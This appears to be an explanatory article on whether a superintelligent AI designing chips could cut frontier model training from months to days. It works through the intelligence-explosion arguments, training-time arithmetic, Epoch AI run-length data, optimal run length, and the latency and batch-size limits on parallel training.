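# Could a singularity-level AI cut the training of a new frontier model from months to days?

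## The claim and how a frontier model is trained

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make one through a training run, an enormous computation that usually takes months on many thousands of specialised chips. Some forecasters expect an AI far beyond human ability to design much better chips, so that each new generation of models could train in days and on far less power.

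The strongest version of the claim describes a loop. An AI designs a chip that does more arithmetic per second, and per watt, than any human design. A data centre full of those chips trains a more capable AI, sooner and with less electricity. The new AI is a better chip designer, so it finds the next improvement faster, and the loop repeats. Each round only has to produce a somewhat better designer for the loop to continue.

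### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument concerns how capable the machines become and does not specify how long each round of design takes.

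Other writers added the timing, in an argument that the philosopher David Chalmers calls the "speed explosion" in *The Singularity* (2010). He credits it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who set it out in 1985, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who restated it briefly in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and human-level AIs running on those computers do the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so an infinite number of doublings fits into four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules out the infinite version, though he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits. He also notes that Yudkowsky later marked his article obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument from hardware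 trends.

Training in days is a descendant of this argument, and the same arithmetic exposes its weak spot. The series adds up to four years only because every part of a round shrinks along with the designers' thinking time. Add a fixed six months per round for a factory to make the new chips, and ten doublings take about nine years instead of four. No later round ever drops below six months. (A doubling every six months would still be four times the original pace, so a fixed delay puts a ceiling on the explosion and leaves room for a large speed-up.)

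The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did much to popularize the idea in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). He expected machines of greater than human intelligence to create still more intelligent ones on ever shorter time scales. He also said this might never happen, because hardware progress could level off if nobody managed to automate the design work behind further improvements.

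Ricursive Intelligence (2025), founded by Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who created Google's chip-layout system AlphaChip, announced a plan to use AI models to design the next chips, which would then train more advanced models. Jon Peddie Research's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* quotes Goldie as saying that chip design now takes two to three years and that her company's approach cuts this to weeks. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, said in 2026 that an AI model was already designing OpenAI's next one, and that a chain of models generating models would end in superintelligence (Quartz, 2026).

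Ricursive's announcement contains no figure for training time, and Goldie's "weeks" refers to designing a chip. The design still has to be made into a working chip, and enough chips installed in a data centre, before anyone's training run gets shorter. "Training in days" is inferred from the loop, so it is subject to every delay in the loop.

### What "singularity-level" means

A singularity-level AI is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans at research and engineering, including the design of chips and of other AI. Two published definitions come close. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Chalmers's definition is stricter, requiring AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. An AI that merely beats the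 best human engineers might find the chip improvements they would have found in another decade, but it is very hard to put limits, other than physical ones, on what an AI meeting Chalmers's definition could do.

No singularity-level AI exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet." The company reported that its model Claude could match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still had large gaps in choosing which goals to pursue. The division of labour is similar in chip design. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, AI agents can operate design tools, analyse the output and revise a circuit, while human engineers still define the architecture and make the fundamental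 decisions.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

Researchers begin by training many small models, changing one thing at a time (the network's structure, the mix of data, the size of each update), and comparing how well the models predict text that was not in their training data. From the results they draw scaling curves, which relate a model's error to the computation spent on it, and extrapolate to the size of the model they plan to build. The extrapolation can fail because a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for one a thousand times larger. Researchers therefore test promising ideas on progressively larger models, using chips that are also needed for all their other work.

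Meanwhile, other teams prepare the data. They gather web pages, code, books and images, then remove duplicates, junk and questions that would give away the answers to later tests. They also use existing models to write new training text. Software then splits the text into tokens, the units a language model processes and generates, which are each about a word or less.

Pretraining comes next, and for a long time it took far more computation than any other stage. The model starts as a network whose weights are random numbers. At each step, it processes a batch of text, often millions of tokens, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The chips running the model calculate how each weight contributed to the errors, combine their results over the cables that link them, and adjust all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. Many thousands of chips can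 share the work within a step, but the steps must run one after another because each needs the weights the previous one produced.

Post-training makes the text predictor useful. The developer trains it on examples of good answers and then, through reinforcement learning, on its own attempts at tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a program. A checking program or another model scores each attempt, and the developer updates the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model writes each attempt one token after another, so if a task takes three hours, the developer must wait three hours for its score, and extra chips don't shorten that wait.

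Staff, and often outside groups, then test the model by measuring its abilities, looking for dangerous ones and trying to break its safeguards. If they find problems, the model may go back to post-training. To prepare for release, engineers make the model cheap enough to serve to millions of people, and developers often open it to a small group first. Anthropic divides the whole effort into engineering, which includes overseeing the run, and research, which means deciding what to try and interpreting the results. Better chips speed up the arithmetic in these stages but do much less to speed up the deciding and interpreting.

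### How long a run takes

For the run itself, the basic formula is short:

**training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization)**

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. It is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

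As a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six FLOP per weight per token. Predicting a token takes about two operations for each weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections to the weights takes about four more. Many models use only some of their weights for any one token, in which case only those weights count. A model with 300 billion weights that trains on 11 trillion tokens therefore needs about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The scenario *AI 2027* gives the same figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and describes a hypothetical successor trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, fifty times as much.

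A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would deliver 10²⁰ FLOP per second at 40% utilization. At that rate, that larger run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

To bring this down to three days, the developer must train the model 39 times faster. Higher utilization can provide at most a factor of 2.5, since utilization cannot exceed 100%. The rest has to come from more chips, faster chips or a method that needs less arithmetic. These are interchangeable in the formula, but it assumes that utilization doesn't fall as the cluster grows, and in very large clusters it may.

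Power demand depends on whether the speedup comes from more chips or faster ones. Suppose each chip draws one kilowatt, so the cluster draws 100 megawatts before cooling. Thirty-nine times as many chips would finish in three days on the same total energy, but they would draw 3.9 gigawatts while they ran. Chips that are 39 times as fast at the same wattage would keep the draw at 100 megawatts and cut the energy by a factor of 39. The claim that training will need less power as well as less time therefore depends on chips performing more operations per joule.

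### Three questions that "training in days" can mean

The first question is whether a developer could retrain today's model in days. The formula already gives times this short for older models. A run of GPT-4's size, for example, would take a little over two days on the hypothetical cluster. Ordinary progress in chips, without a superhuman designer, keeps bringing more old models into this range.

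Training each *new* frontier model in days is harder, because the size of the run changes too. Willison (2026), a software developer's weblog, transcribes a presentation to investors in which the Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown gave a numerical example. Suppose a model needs 100 units of computation, and researchers find a method that is four times as efficient. The company can now train the same model with 25 units, or spend the full 100 on a more intelligent model that would previously have needed 400. On the same cluster, the first option cuts the training time to a quarter, while the second leaves it unchanged. Better chips present the same choice. If they become 39 times as fast and the next run is 39 times as large, training still takes 116 days.

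The length of a frontier run is thus partly the developer's choice and can't be worked out from the hardware alone. A developer that expected its AI to find better methods every week might well prefer short runs, since a long one commits the chips to methods that are going out of date. If it gained more from scale than from new methods, it would keep its runs long. A singularity-level AI's recommendation would depend on how quickly its ideas improve compared with how much another month of training improves the model.

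The third question, which matters most for the loop, concerns the whole cycle from the first idea to a tested model. A half-trained or untested model would be poor at designing its successor. If every turn of the loop also needs new chips, the cycle includes making them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates delays of about three months to train a new leading model, many months to bring new chip technology into factories and produce a stock of chips, and years to build new factories. Forethought adds that these delays might shrink as AI drives progress. Even so, the chip loop starts out slower than the software loop, and a fast succession of models would more plausibly begin with better training methods on existing chips.

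### Amdahl's law

According to Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, when only one part of a process gets faster, the unchanged part limits the total speedup. If the part that took a fraction *p* of the original time becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

Speeding up the training run alone has a limited effect on the whole development cycle. In a hypothetical example, a developer spends 90 days on the training run and 120 days on everything else (experiments, data, post-training and tests), so the cycle takes 210 days. If new chips make the run 30 times faster, it takes three days and the cycle takes 123, which is only 1.7 times faster. Even an instantaneous run would make the cycle only 1.75 times faster.

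A singularity-level AI would also speed up the other 120 days by writing the code, designing the experiments and reading the results at machine speed. If it made that work ten times as fast, the 120 days would shrink to 12 and the cycle to 15. But the law applies again to any work the AI can't speed up much. Suppose that 30 of the 120 days consist of things that extra intelligence barely shortens, such as long test runs or a trial period with real users. The cycle then takes 3 + 9 + 30 = 42 days. This is five times as fast as before, and those 30 days make up most of the remaining time.

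Anthropic encountered a mild form of the problem when Claude began producing much more of its code and human review became a new bottleneck. Having AI review the code too would remove that bottleneck, if the company trusted the reviewer. Other constraints don't involve people. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, on "data and compute bottlenecks", and Anthropic expects that if AI fully takes over AI research, the supply of computation and the discovery of more efficient methods will determine how fast research advances.

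Developers can also start one model while another is still in training. Four teams on staggered 210-day schedules could finish a model roughly every 52 days. This shortens the gap between releases but not the 210 days it takes to build each model, and a model that is half built when its predecessor comes out will have had no help from it during the first half.

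## Records of past runs: why frontier training takes months

Developers rarely publish how long they trained a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has gathered the available figures into a public database, which gives a training time for only 558 of its 3,731 models (15%).

### How long the known runs took

Epoch AI's staff work from papers, press releases and news reports, and enter a training time only where somebody has reported one. The figure is elapsed time, so ten chips working for one hour count as one hour. It covers every phase, including post-training, but excludes time spent training any already public model that the developer started from. Some disclosures are too vague to be much use, and Epoch AI's *AI models* gives the example of developers who say only that training took "months".

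Epoch estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. It fitted a line to the logarithm of training time against publication date for 38 models with known training times, each among the five largest by training computation when it was released. Training time for notable AI models of every kind has grown more slowly since 2010, at 1.2-fold a year.

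These are some of the largest language models for which Epoch AI lists a training time:

| Model | Developer | Published | Computation (FLOP) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 days |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 38 days |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 days |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 days |
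| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 days |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 days |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 days |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 days |

Run length rose sixfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and then stopped rising. The last six models in the table are the only ones above 10²⁵ FLOP with a listed training time, and all six took between 89 and 104 days. Grok 3 used almost 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 but trained for five fewer days. The growth of 1.4-fold a year is therefore an average of a steep rise and a plateau, though developers that don't publish their run lengths may be training for longer.

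Smaller training runs can also take a long time. Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, took 180 days but used less than a fifth of GPT-4's computation. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a language model that cost about €500,000 to train, includes an unusually detailed log. The longest phase took about 23 days on up to 512 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that most developers train on). A later phase, mid-training, used only about 5% of the total GPU-hours but took seven days because the developers ran it on just 64 GPUs. On all 512, it would have taken about a day.

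### The 2026 models

Much less information is available about the newest models. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said it trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest run so far, using more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Greg Brockman confirmed the number of GPUs in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, but he did not say how long the run took and declined to discuss the model's internal details.

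The news site Infobae estimates the run at 90 to 120 days but cites no source. Its cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion can't confirm that duration, because it is what 100,000 GPUs cost over the same 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour.

If the estimate is about right, training times have stayed on their plateau. Epoch's trend line would put a frontier run published in September 2026 at nearly seven months, roughly twice the estimate. The amount of computation would have grown far more than the duration. In 90 to 120 days, the hypothetical 100,000-chip cluster described earlier would perform between 8 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, about 40 to 50 times GPT-4's total.

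### GPT-4 again, in days

Newer data centres can do many more training runs in the same time if the model stays the same size. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, written for Epoch, Lee (2025) calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, then the largest data centre, could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that the original took.

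Lee expected another site, Colossus 2, to more than double those numbers by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin to pass 225 runs a month by the end of 2027. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had become the world's largest AI data centre by November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

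Lee's calculation counts 23 GPT-4 runs going on side by side at Fairwater Atlanta, each using a twenty-third of the site for a full month. It doesn't show that the whole site could finish one run in 1.3 days (30 days divided by 23). To do that, Microsoft would have to spread every training step over 23 times as many chips and complete each step in a twenty-third of the time. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that putting more GPUs on one run means moving more data every second. The steps must also still follow one another.

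Even if a single run could make good use of only a fifth of the site, it would finish in about six and a half days. Matching GPT-4's ability should also take less computation than GPT-4 did, because training methods have improved. Epoch's central estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which would cut the computation needed to a ninth after two years. So for a fixed level of capability, training time has already fallen most of the way from months to days, with human engineers leading the work on chips and methods.

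### Why a very long run doesn't pay

A developer with 100,000 GPUs could also train for two years and get a much larger model than Astra. According to *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), this is a bad idea because the developer commits to the chips and methods available on the first day. A rival who starts a year later with better chips and methods can overtake them before they finish.

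Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the most computation by a deadline *T*. It has to choose a start date, *S*. The computation per second that its money buys grows exponentially, as H₀ × e^(*gS*), where H₀ is the starting level and *g* is the rate of progress. It buys its chips on the start date and runs them until the deadline, which gives:

**total computation = H₀ × e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*)**

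A later start makes the first part larger and the second part smaller. To find the best compromise, differentiate with respect to *S*:

**rate of change = H₀ × e^(*gS*) × [*g*(*T* − *S*) − 1]**

This is positive as long as the time left is more than 1/*g*, so waiting still pays. Once the time left falls below 1/*g*, each further day of waiting loses more than it gains. The best moment to start is when exactly 1/*g* remains, and the best run length is therefore:

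**L = 1/*g***

The same result follows from considering a one-day delay. Delaying a 100-day run by one day loses 1% of the running time, so the delay is worth it if chips improve by more than 1% a day.

The rate *g* is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, and the rates for different inputs add up. In Epoch's more recent update, the computation a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year, which gives 0.30, and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, which gives 1.10, for a total of 1.40. The limit on run length, 1/*g*, is then 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If run lengths kept growing 1.4-fold a year, they would reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

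The limit on run length depends heavily on which inputs count. With better chips alone, Sevilla and colleagues calculated a limit of 3.6 years. Adding better algorithms reduced it to 1.2 years, using an older, slower estimate of algorithmic progress from image recognition. Including growing budgets reduced it to 6.5 months, because a developer who waits has more money to spend. But a developer that can add new chips during a run doesn't need to wait for the money, which raises the limit to 10.2 months. Epoch leaves budgets out of its 8.6-month estimate because it thinks developers can now add chips during a run, with some engineering effort.

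Extra length thus stops helping at roughly nine months, and a developer loses surprisingly little by training for well under that. With *g* at 1.40, a 90-day run gets about two-thirds of the effective compute (physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) of an 8.6-month run that has the same budget and ends on the same day. That looks like a reasonable tradeoff, since the shorter run ties up the chips for only a third of the time. A three-day run, however, would get only about 3% of the 8.6-month run's effective compute.

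### What faster progress would do to the limit

The best run length, L, is 1/*g*, so it is inversely proportional to the rate of progress. If AI made chips and algorithms improve ten times as fast as they do now, the best length would fall from nine months to about 27 days. Reducing it to three days would require progress about 90 times as fast as today's.

At the present rate, the effective compute that a dollar buys doubles about every six months. At ten times the rate, it would double roughly every 18 days. Three-day runs would be the best choice only if it kept doubling about every two days. An AI might find new algorithms at that pace for a while, but it is much harder to see how anyone could design, manufacture and install better chips that fast.

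Chips also make up the smaller part of *g*, so in this model the chip-design loop would shorten runs much less than better training methods would. If AI sped up chip progress tenfold and algorithms kept improving at today's rate, the best run length would fall only to about 89 days, which is roughly how long frontier runs already take. If AI instead sped up algorithmic progress tenfold and chips kept improving at today's rate, it would fall to about 32 days.

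A single great leap in chip design wouldn't shorten the best run at all. The starting level H₀ drops out of the derivation, and only the rate of improvement is left. Suppose a singularity-level AI delivered a chip 100 times as fast as any before it, and progress then returned to normal. The developer would do best to train a model on 100 times as much computation, for the same nine months. (While everybody was waiting for the new chip, of course, starting a long run on the old ones would be foolish.)

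### Whether developers follow the rule

In 2023 a student mentored by Epoch's researchers tested the rule against 95 past training runs. The longest lasted six months, exceeding only the tightest version of the limit, which a newer estimate of algorithmic progress had lowered to 5.4 months. Epoch's current list includes two longer runs, OpenAI Five at 296 days and DreamerV3 at 272, but both are game-playing systems, not large language models.

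The records support the reasoning behind the rule less well than they support the limit itself. Developers who were trading running time against better chips would buy recent ones, but the average run used a type of GPU that was two and a half years old, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. Shorter runs would also tend to have better chips, but in nearly every year longer and shorter runs had hardware of about the same quality. Even among the larger runs, developers didn't train for long enough to get the most computation for their money.

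Developers have good reasons not to plan training runs around future hardware. New GPUs come out every year or two, so a developer who postpones a three-month run by a few weeks usually ends up with the same chips. The formula also charges the chips' whole price to one run, even though they keep their value for the next project. People connected with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said that researchers don't plan this way because jumps in hardware are too hard to predict.

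Renting is the most awkward case for the rule. A developer that can rent any number of chips for any length of time should wait until the last possible moment, then rent an enormous number and train very briefly. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge this but set it aside because the largest runs take up too much of the available capacity for a developer to rent on that scale. The economics can therefore favour very short runs even at today's rate of progress, but the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of using them all on one run prevent this.

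The student concluded, with more than 95% confidence, that the rule doesn't describe how developers had chosen their run lengths, but still found its upper limits plausible. Epoch conceded much of this in its reply. One of its researchers wrote that developers mostly weigh how much the model is still improving against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing it later. He still expected a limit of about a year to hold while hardware and algorithms kept improving at recent rates.

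That seems right, so the 27-day figure isn't a forecast. Developers who ignore the rule now could keep ignoring it if progress sped up, but they would lose more effective compute by doing so. At ten times today's pace, a 90-day run would get about 30% of the effective compute of a run of the best length. At thirty times, it would get less than a thousandth, and three-month runs would no longer be viable for any developer.

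### Where the speed went

Epoch AI estimates that, for the largest models since 2018, the speed of each chip grew 1.41-fold a year and the number of chips in a run grew 1.69-fold. Together, these increases let a developer do about 2.4 times as much arithmetic per second each year as the year before. If developers had used all of that extra speed to finish sooner, a run of GPT-4's size would have shrunk from 95 days in March 2023 to under five by September 2026.

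In the same data, developers instead made their runs longer, by a factor of 1.53 a year. Total training computation grew about 4.2-fold a year, and roughly a third of that growth came from the extra time. Epoch points out that once runs stop getting longer, computation will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

Competition can shorten a training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* suggests that OpenAI could have put more time and computation into GPT-5 but probably chose not to because of market pressure. But developers also compete to have the best model, and up to now that has usually meant using every available chip for about three months.

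The same choice is coming up again. According to The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, Huang congratulated OpenAI on Astra and said that 400,000 GPUs were coming online next. If utilization holds up and the press estimate of Astra's run is right, OpenAI could train another Astra on them in 22 to 30 days. Infobae reports that Huang expects the next model to use all 400,000.

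## Theory: how short a training run can be made

If training time fell in proportion to the number of GPUs, training another Astra would take 22 to 30 days on 400,000 GPUs and three days on three to four million. Adding GPUs eventually saves less time than this, because parts of a training run have to happen in order and GPUs that share work also spend time exchanging results.

### What has to happen in order

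A language model is a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before, so layer 50 can't begin on a piece of text until layer 49 has finished with it. At every training step, text goes through the whole stack (the forward pass), and then corrections go back through it in reverse (the backward pass). The next step can't start until the weights have been updated.

Most of the arithmetic inside a layer consists of multiplying large matrices. Many GPUs can share one multiplication, but they handle small pieces less efficiently. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. To stay busy, it needs matrices at least roughly 900 numbers wide, because larger matrices involve more operations for each number the chip fetches. If a developer splits the work into much smaller pieces, the H100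 spends most of its time waiting for data.

GPUs also wait for each other. Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection carries per second, and latency is the delay before even a tiny message arrives. Buying more GPUs and cables increases total bandwidth but doesn't reduce latency.

### Four ways to share the work

*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models how far developers can spread a single training run across chips. It describes four methods for doing this, and large runs combine several of them.

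In data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds its own copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups exchange their corrections only once per step, so they communicate less often than under any other method. However, the batch must be large enough to split among all the groups.

Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices, so each GPU multiplies by one part of a matrix. The GPUs have to combine their partial results after every one or two multiplications, so developers tend to use this method only within small groups of GPUs that have the fastest connections.

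In pipeline parallelism, different GPUs hold different layers, and text passes through them in order. The later GPUs sit idle until the first text reaches them, so developers split each batch into "microbatches" and feed them in one after another. With eight stages and 32 microbatches, a simple schedule leaves each GPU idle 18% of the time. Newer schedules can remove nearly all of this idle time if there are enough microbatches.

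Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one or a few of them. Different GPUs hold different experts, so each token travels to the GPUs that hold the experts chosen for it.

Combining methods requires less communication than pushing one to an extreme, because the communication overheads add up while the numbers of GPUs multiply. Epoch AI gives the example of Falcon-180B, whose developers used 64-way data parallelism, 8-way pipeline parallelism and 8-way tensor parallelism on 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. But each token still has to go through the layers in order, and training steps still have to run one after another.

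### The critical batch size

The obvious way to reduce the number of steps is to process more text in each one. Each step uses a batch of text to estimate how the weights should change. When the batch is small, the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch makes each step about twice as useful. Once the estimate is accurate, adding more text changes it little. The critical batch size is roughly the point where this starts to happen.

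Sam McCandlish and colleagues published a formula for the tradeoff in 2018. If *B* is the batch size and *B*crit the critical batch size, then reaching a given level of performance takes:

**data = minimum data × (1 + *B*/*B*crit)**

**steps = minimum steps × (1 + *B*crit/*B*)**

At the critical batch size, the developer needs twice the minimum data and twice the minimum number of steps. A batch ten times larger requires 5.5 times as much data but reduces the number of steps by only 45%, and even an infinitely large batch would only halve the number of steps.

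If AI-designed chips made arithmetic almost free, the developer could use enormous batches despite the wasted computation, but this would never eliminate more than half of the training steps. To eliminate more, it would need a training method that raised the critical batch size.

### The latency wall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated the shortest possible run from these constraints. They assume the "Chinchilla" rule of thumb that training makes the best use of computation with about 20 tokens per weight. A model with *N* weights then needs 20*N* tokens, and if each batch contains *b* tokens, training takes 20*N*/*b* steps.

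Each step has to get through all *L* layers in both directions. In their simplified model, a layer involves two matrix multiplications, one after the other, in each direction. That makes 4*L* multiplications in a row, none of which can take less time than the latency. Multiplying the number of steps by the minimum time for each one gives:

**minimum training time = 80 × *N* × *L* × latency ÷ *b***

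This formula gives the latency wall, the largest model that the developer can train within a given time limit. It does not include the number of chips or the speed of their arithmetic.

Doubling the time limit doubles the largest possible *N*, the number of weights. The larger model also trains on twice as many tokens, so the run takes four times as much compute (6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*² FLOP). The compute of the largest feasible run therefore scales with the square of the time limit.

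Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use 100 layers, a batch of 4 million tokens and a latency of 9 microseconds per matrix multiplication. About half of that latency comes from the GPU itself, as they measured a minimum of 4.5 microseconds on Nvidia's A100 even for very small matrices. The rest comes from the network. With these values, the largest model trainable in three months has about 430 trillion weights and takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train.

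A run at the wall would leave most of its GPUs idle most of the time. Keeping them busy requires a full pipeline, which cuts the largest possible run to about a ninth of that size, or 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Bandwidth usually becomes a problem much earlier than latency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a simulator that tries different ways of splitting a run across a cluster and picks the fastest. They count a run as efficient if it achieves at least 80% of the utilization that a single GPU can sustain. For three-month runs on H100s in the usual groups of eight, utilization falls below this threshold at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

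These figures are rough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their latency estimates good only to within a factor of 10 to 100, because errors in latency, depth or batch size get squared. They also assume that GPUs never fail, which makes the limits somewhat optimistic.

### The same limits for a three-day run

Three days is a thirtieth of three months, so by the square rule the limits fall by a factor of 900. The three-month figures in this table come from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, and the three-day figures are calculations from their formula:

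| Limit | Three months (FLOP) | Three days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Latency wall | 2 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Efficient training, counting latency only | 3 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| Efficient training on H100 nodes | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| H100 nodes with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| H100s with fast links across the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| H100s with both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10²⁸ |

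The largest training run Epoch AI had estimated as of July 2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra's was probably about twice as large. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations, which fits the earlier estimate from the number of GPUs.

A three-day run of Astra's size is well below the latency wall, and could be fairly efficient if latency were the only limit. By the formula, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least about 14 hours, and an efficient one just under two days. But H100 nodes have limited bandwidth, so on them the shortest efficient run of that size would take about 20 days. The developer could go faster by adding GPUs and accepting that they would be idle more often, but it would then need far more than four million.

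If Lee's 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month were done one at a time, each would have to finish in 1.3 days, but the shortest efficient run of that size on H100 nodes takes about three days.

OpenAI already has something better than H100 nodes. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes Huang as saying that OpenAI trained Astra on Grace Blackwell NVLink72 systems. These connect 72 GPUs with Nvidia's fastest links, instead of eight. The limit for Astra's hardware is therefore probably somewhere between the H100 row and the row with fast links everywhere. Even the upper of those two rows allows only 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three days, a bit less than half of Astra's run. (For mixture-of-experts models, the equivalent figure is about 8 × 10²⁶.)

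A separate estimate by Epoch AI is less favourable to short runs. It counts more multiplications per layer and includes the delay when messages pass through several levels of network switches, which can bring the latency to around 400 microseconds per layer at each step, compared with 36 in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula. On the other hand, Epoch starts from a much larger batch of 60 million tokens, the size that people have speculated OpenAI used for GPT-4. It puts the wall between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP for runs of up to nine months. By the same square rule, the wall for a three-day run would be about 4 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP, so Astra's run could be on either side of it.

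The limits matter much more if a developer wants to train every new frontier model in three days. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. If latency, depth and batch size stayed the same, the minimum training time would grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year. A frontier run that needs at least 14 hours in 2026 would need at least 32 in 2027 and 72 in 2028. A three-day run would therefore be barely possible by 2028, unless latency or training methods improved.

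### What better chips would change

Increasing a chip's arithmetic speed doesn't move the latency wall, and it lowers the limit on *efficient* training if memory and network bandwidth don't keep up. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's equations, doubling a GPU's arithmetic speed without increasing either bandwidth makes the largest efficient run sixteen times smaller. The run doesn't get slower, but more of the chip's added speed goes unused. This has already happened to some extent, since they put the limit for three-month runs at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP on the A100 and 2 × 10²⁸ on the much faster H100.

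A singularity-level AI would presumably notice this and design the whole cluster together, with latency as a natural target. The limits depend on the square of latency, so cutting it to a tenth allows runs 100 times as large, which would raise the three-day wall from 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. But lower latency alone helps much less if bandwidth is already the bottleneck, and in the simulations it raises the efficient limit only fivefold. Fast links between all the GPUs raise that limit twentyfold, and the two improvements together raise it about 2,500-fold, which would be enough for an efficient three-day run 60 times the size of Astra's.

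It is hard to say whether anyone could build such a cluster. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think that a tenfold reduction in latency, to 0.9 microseconds, may be the most possible without a major change in technology, because that is only a few times as long as a GPU takes to read from its own memory. Epoch AI found that latency had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance. Distance also matters, since light in a glass fibre covers only about 180 metres in 0.9 microseconds. A brilliant designer could place the GPUs that communicate most often next to each other, but could not make the signal travel faster.

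Some improvements don't require new physics. A network with direct links between all nodes would avoid the delay from passing messages through several levels of switches, although it would be much more complicated to build. Epoch AI also mentions that Meta modified Nvidia's communication software to train Llama 3.1 and reported saving tens of microseconds per exchange. An AI that was very good at engineering could probably find more such savings, and they could apply to chips the developer already owns.

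### Whether batches can keep growing

Larger batches have the same effect on the wall as lower latency. Ten times as many tokens per batch allows a run 100 times as large. It is hard to determine how far the critical batch size can rise. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph complained in 2024 that this question had received very little attention, but it has received much more since.

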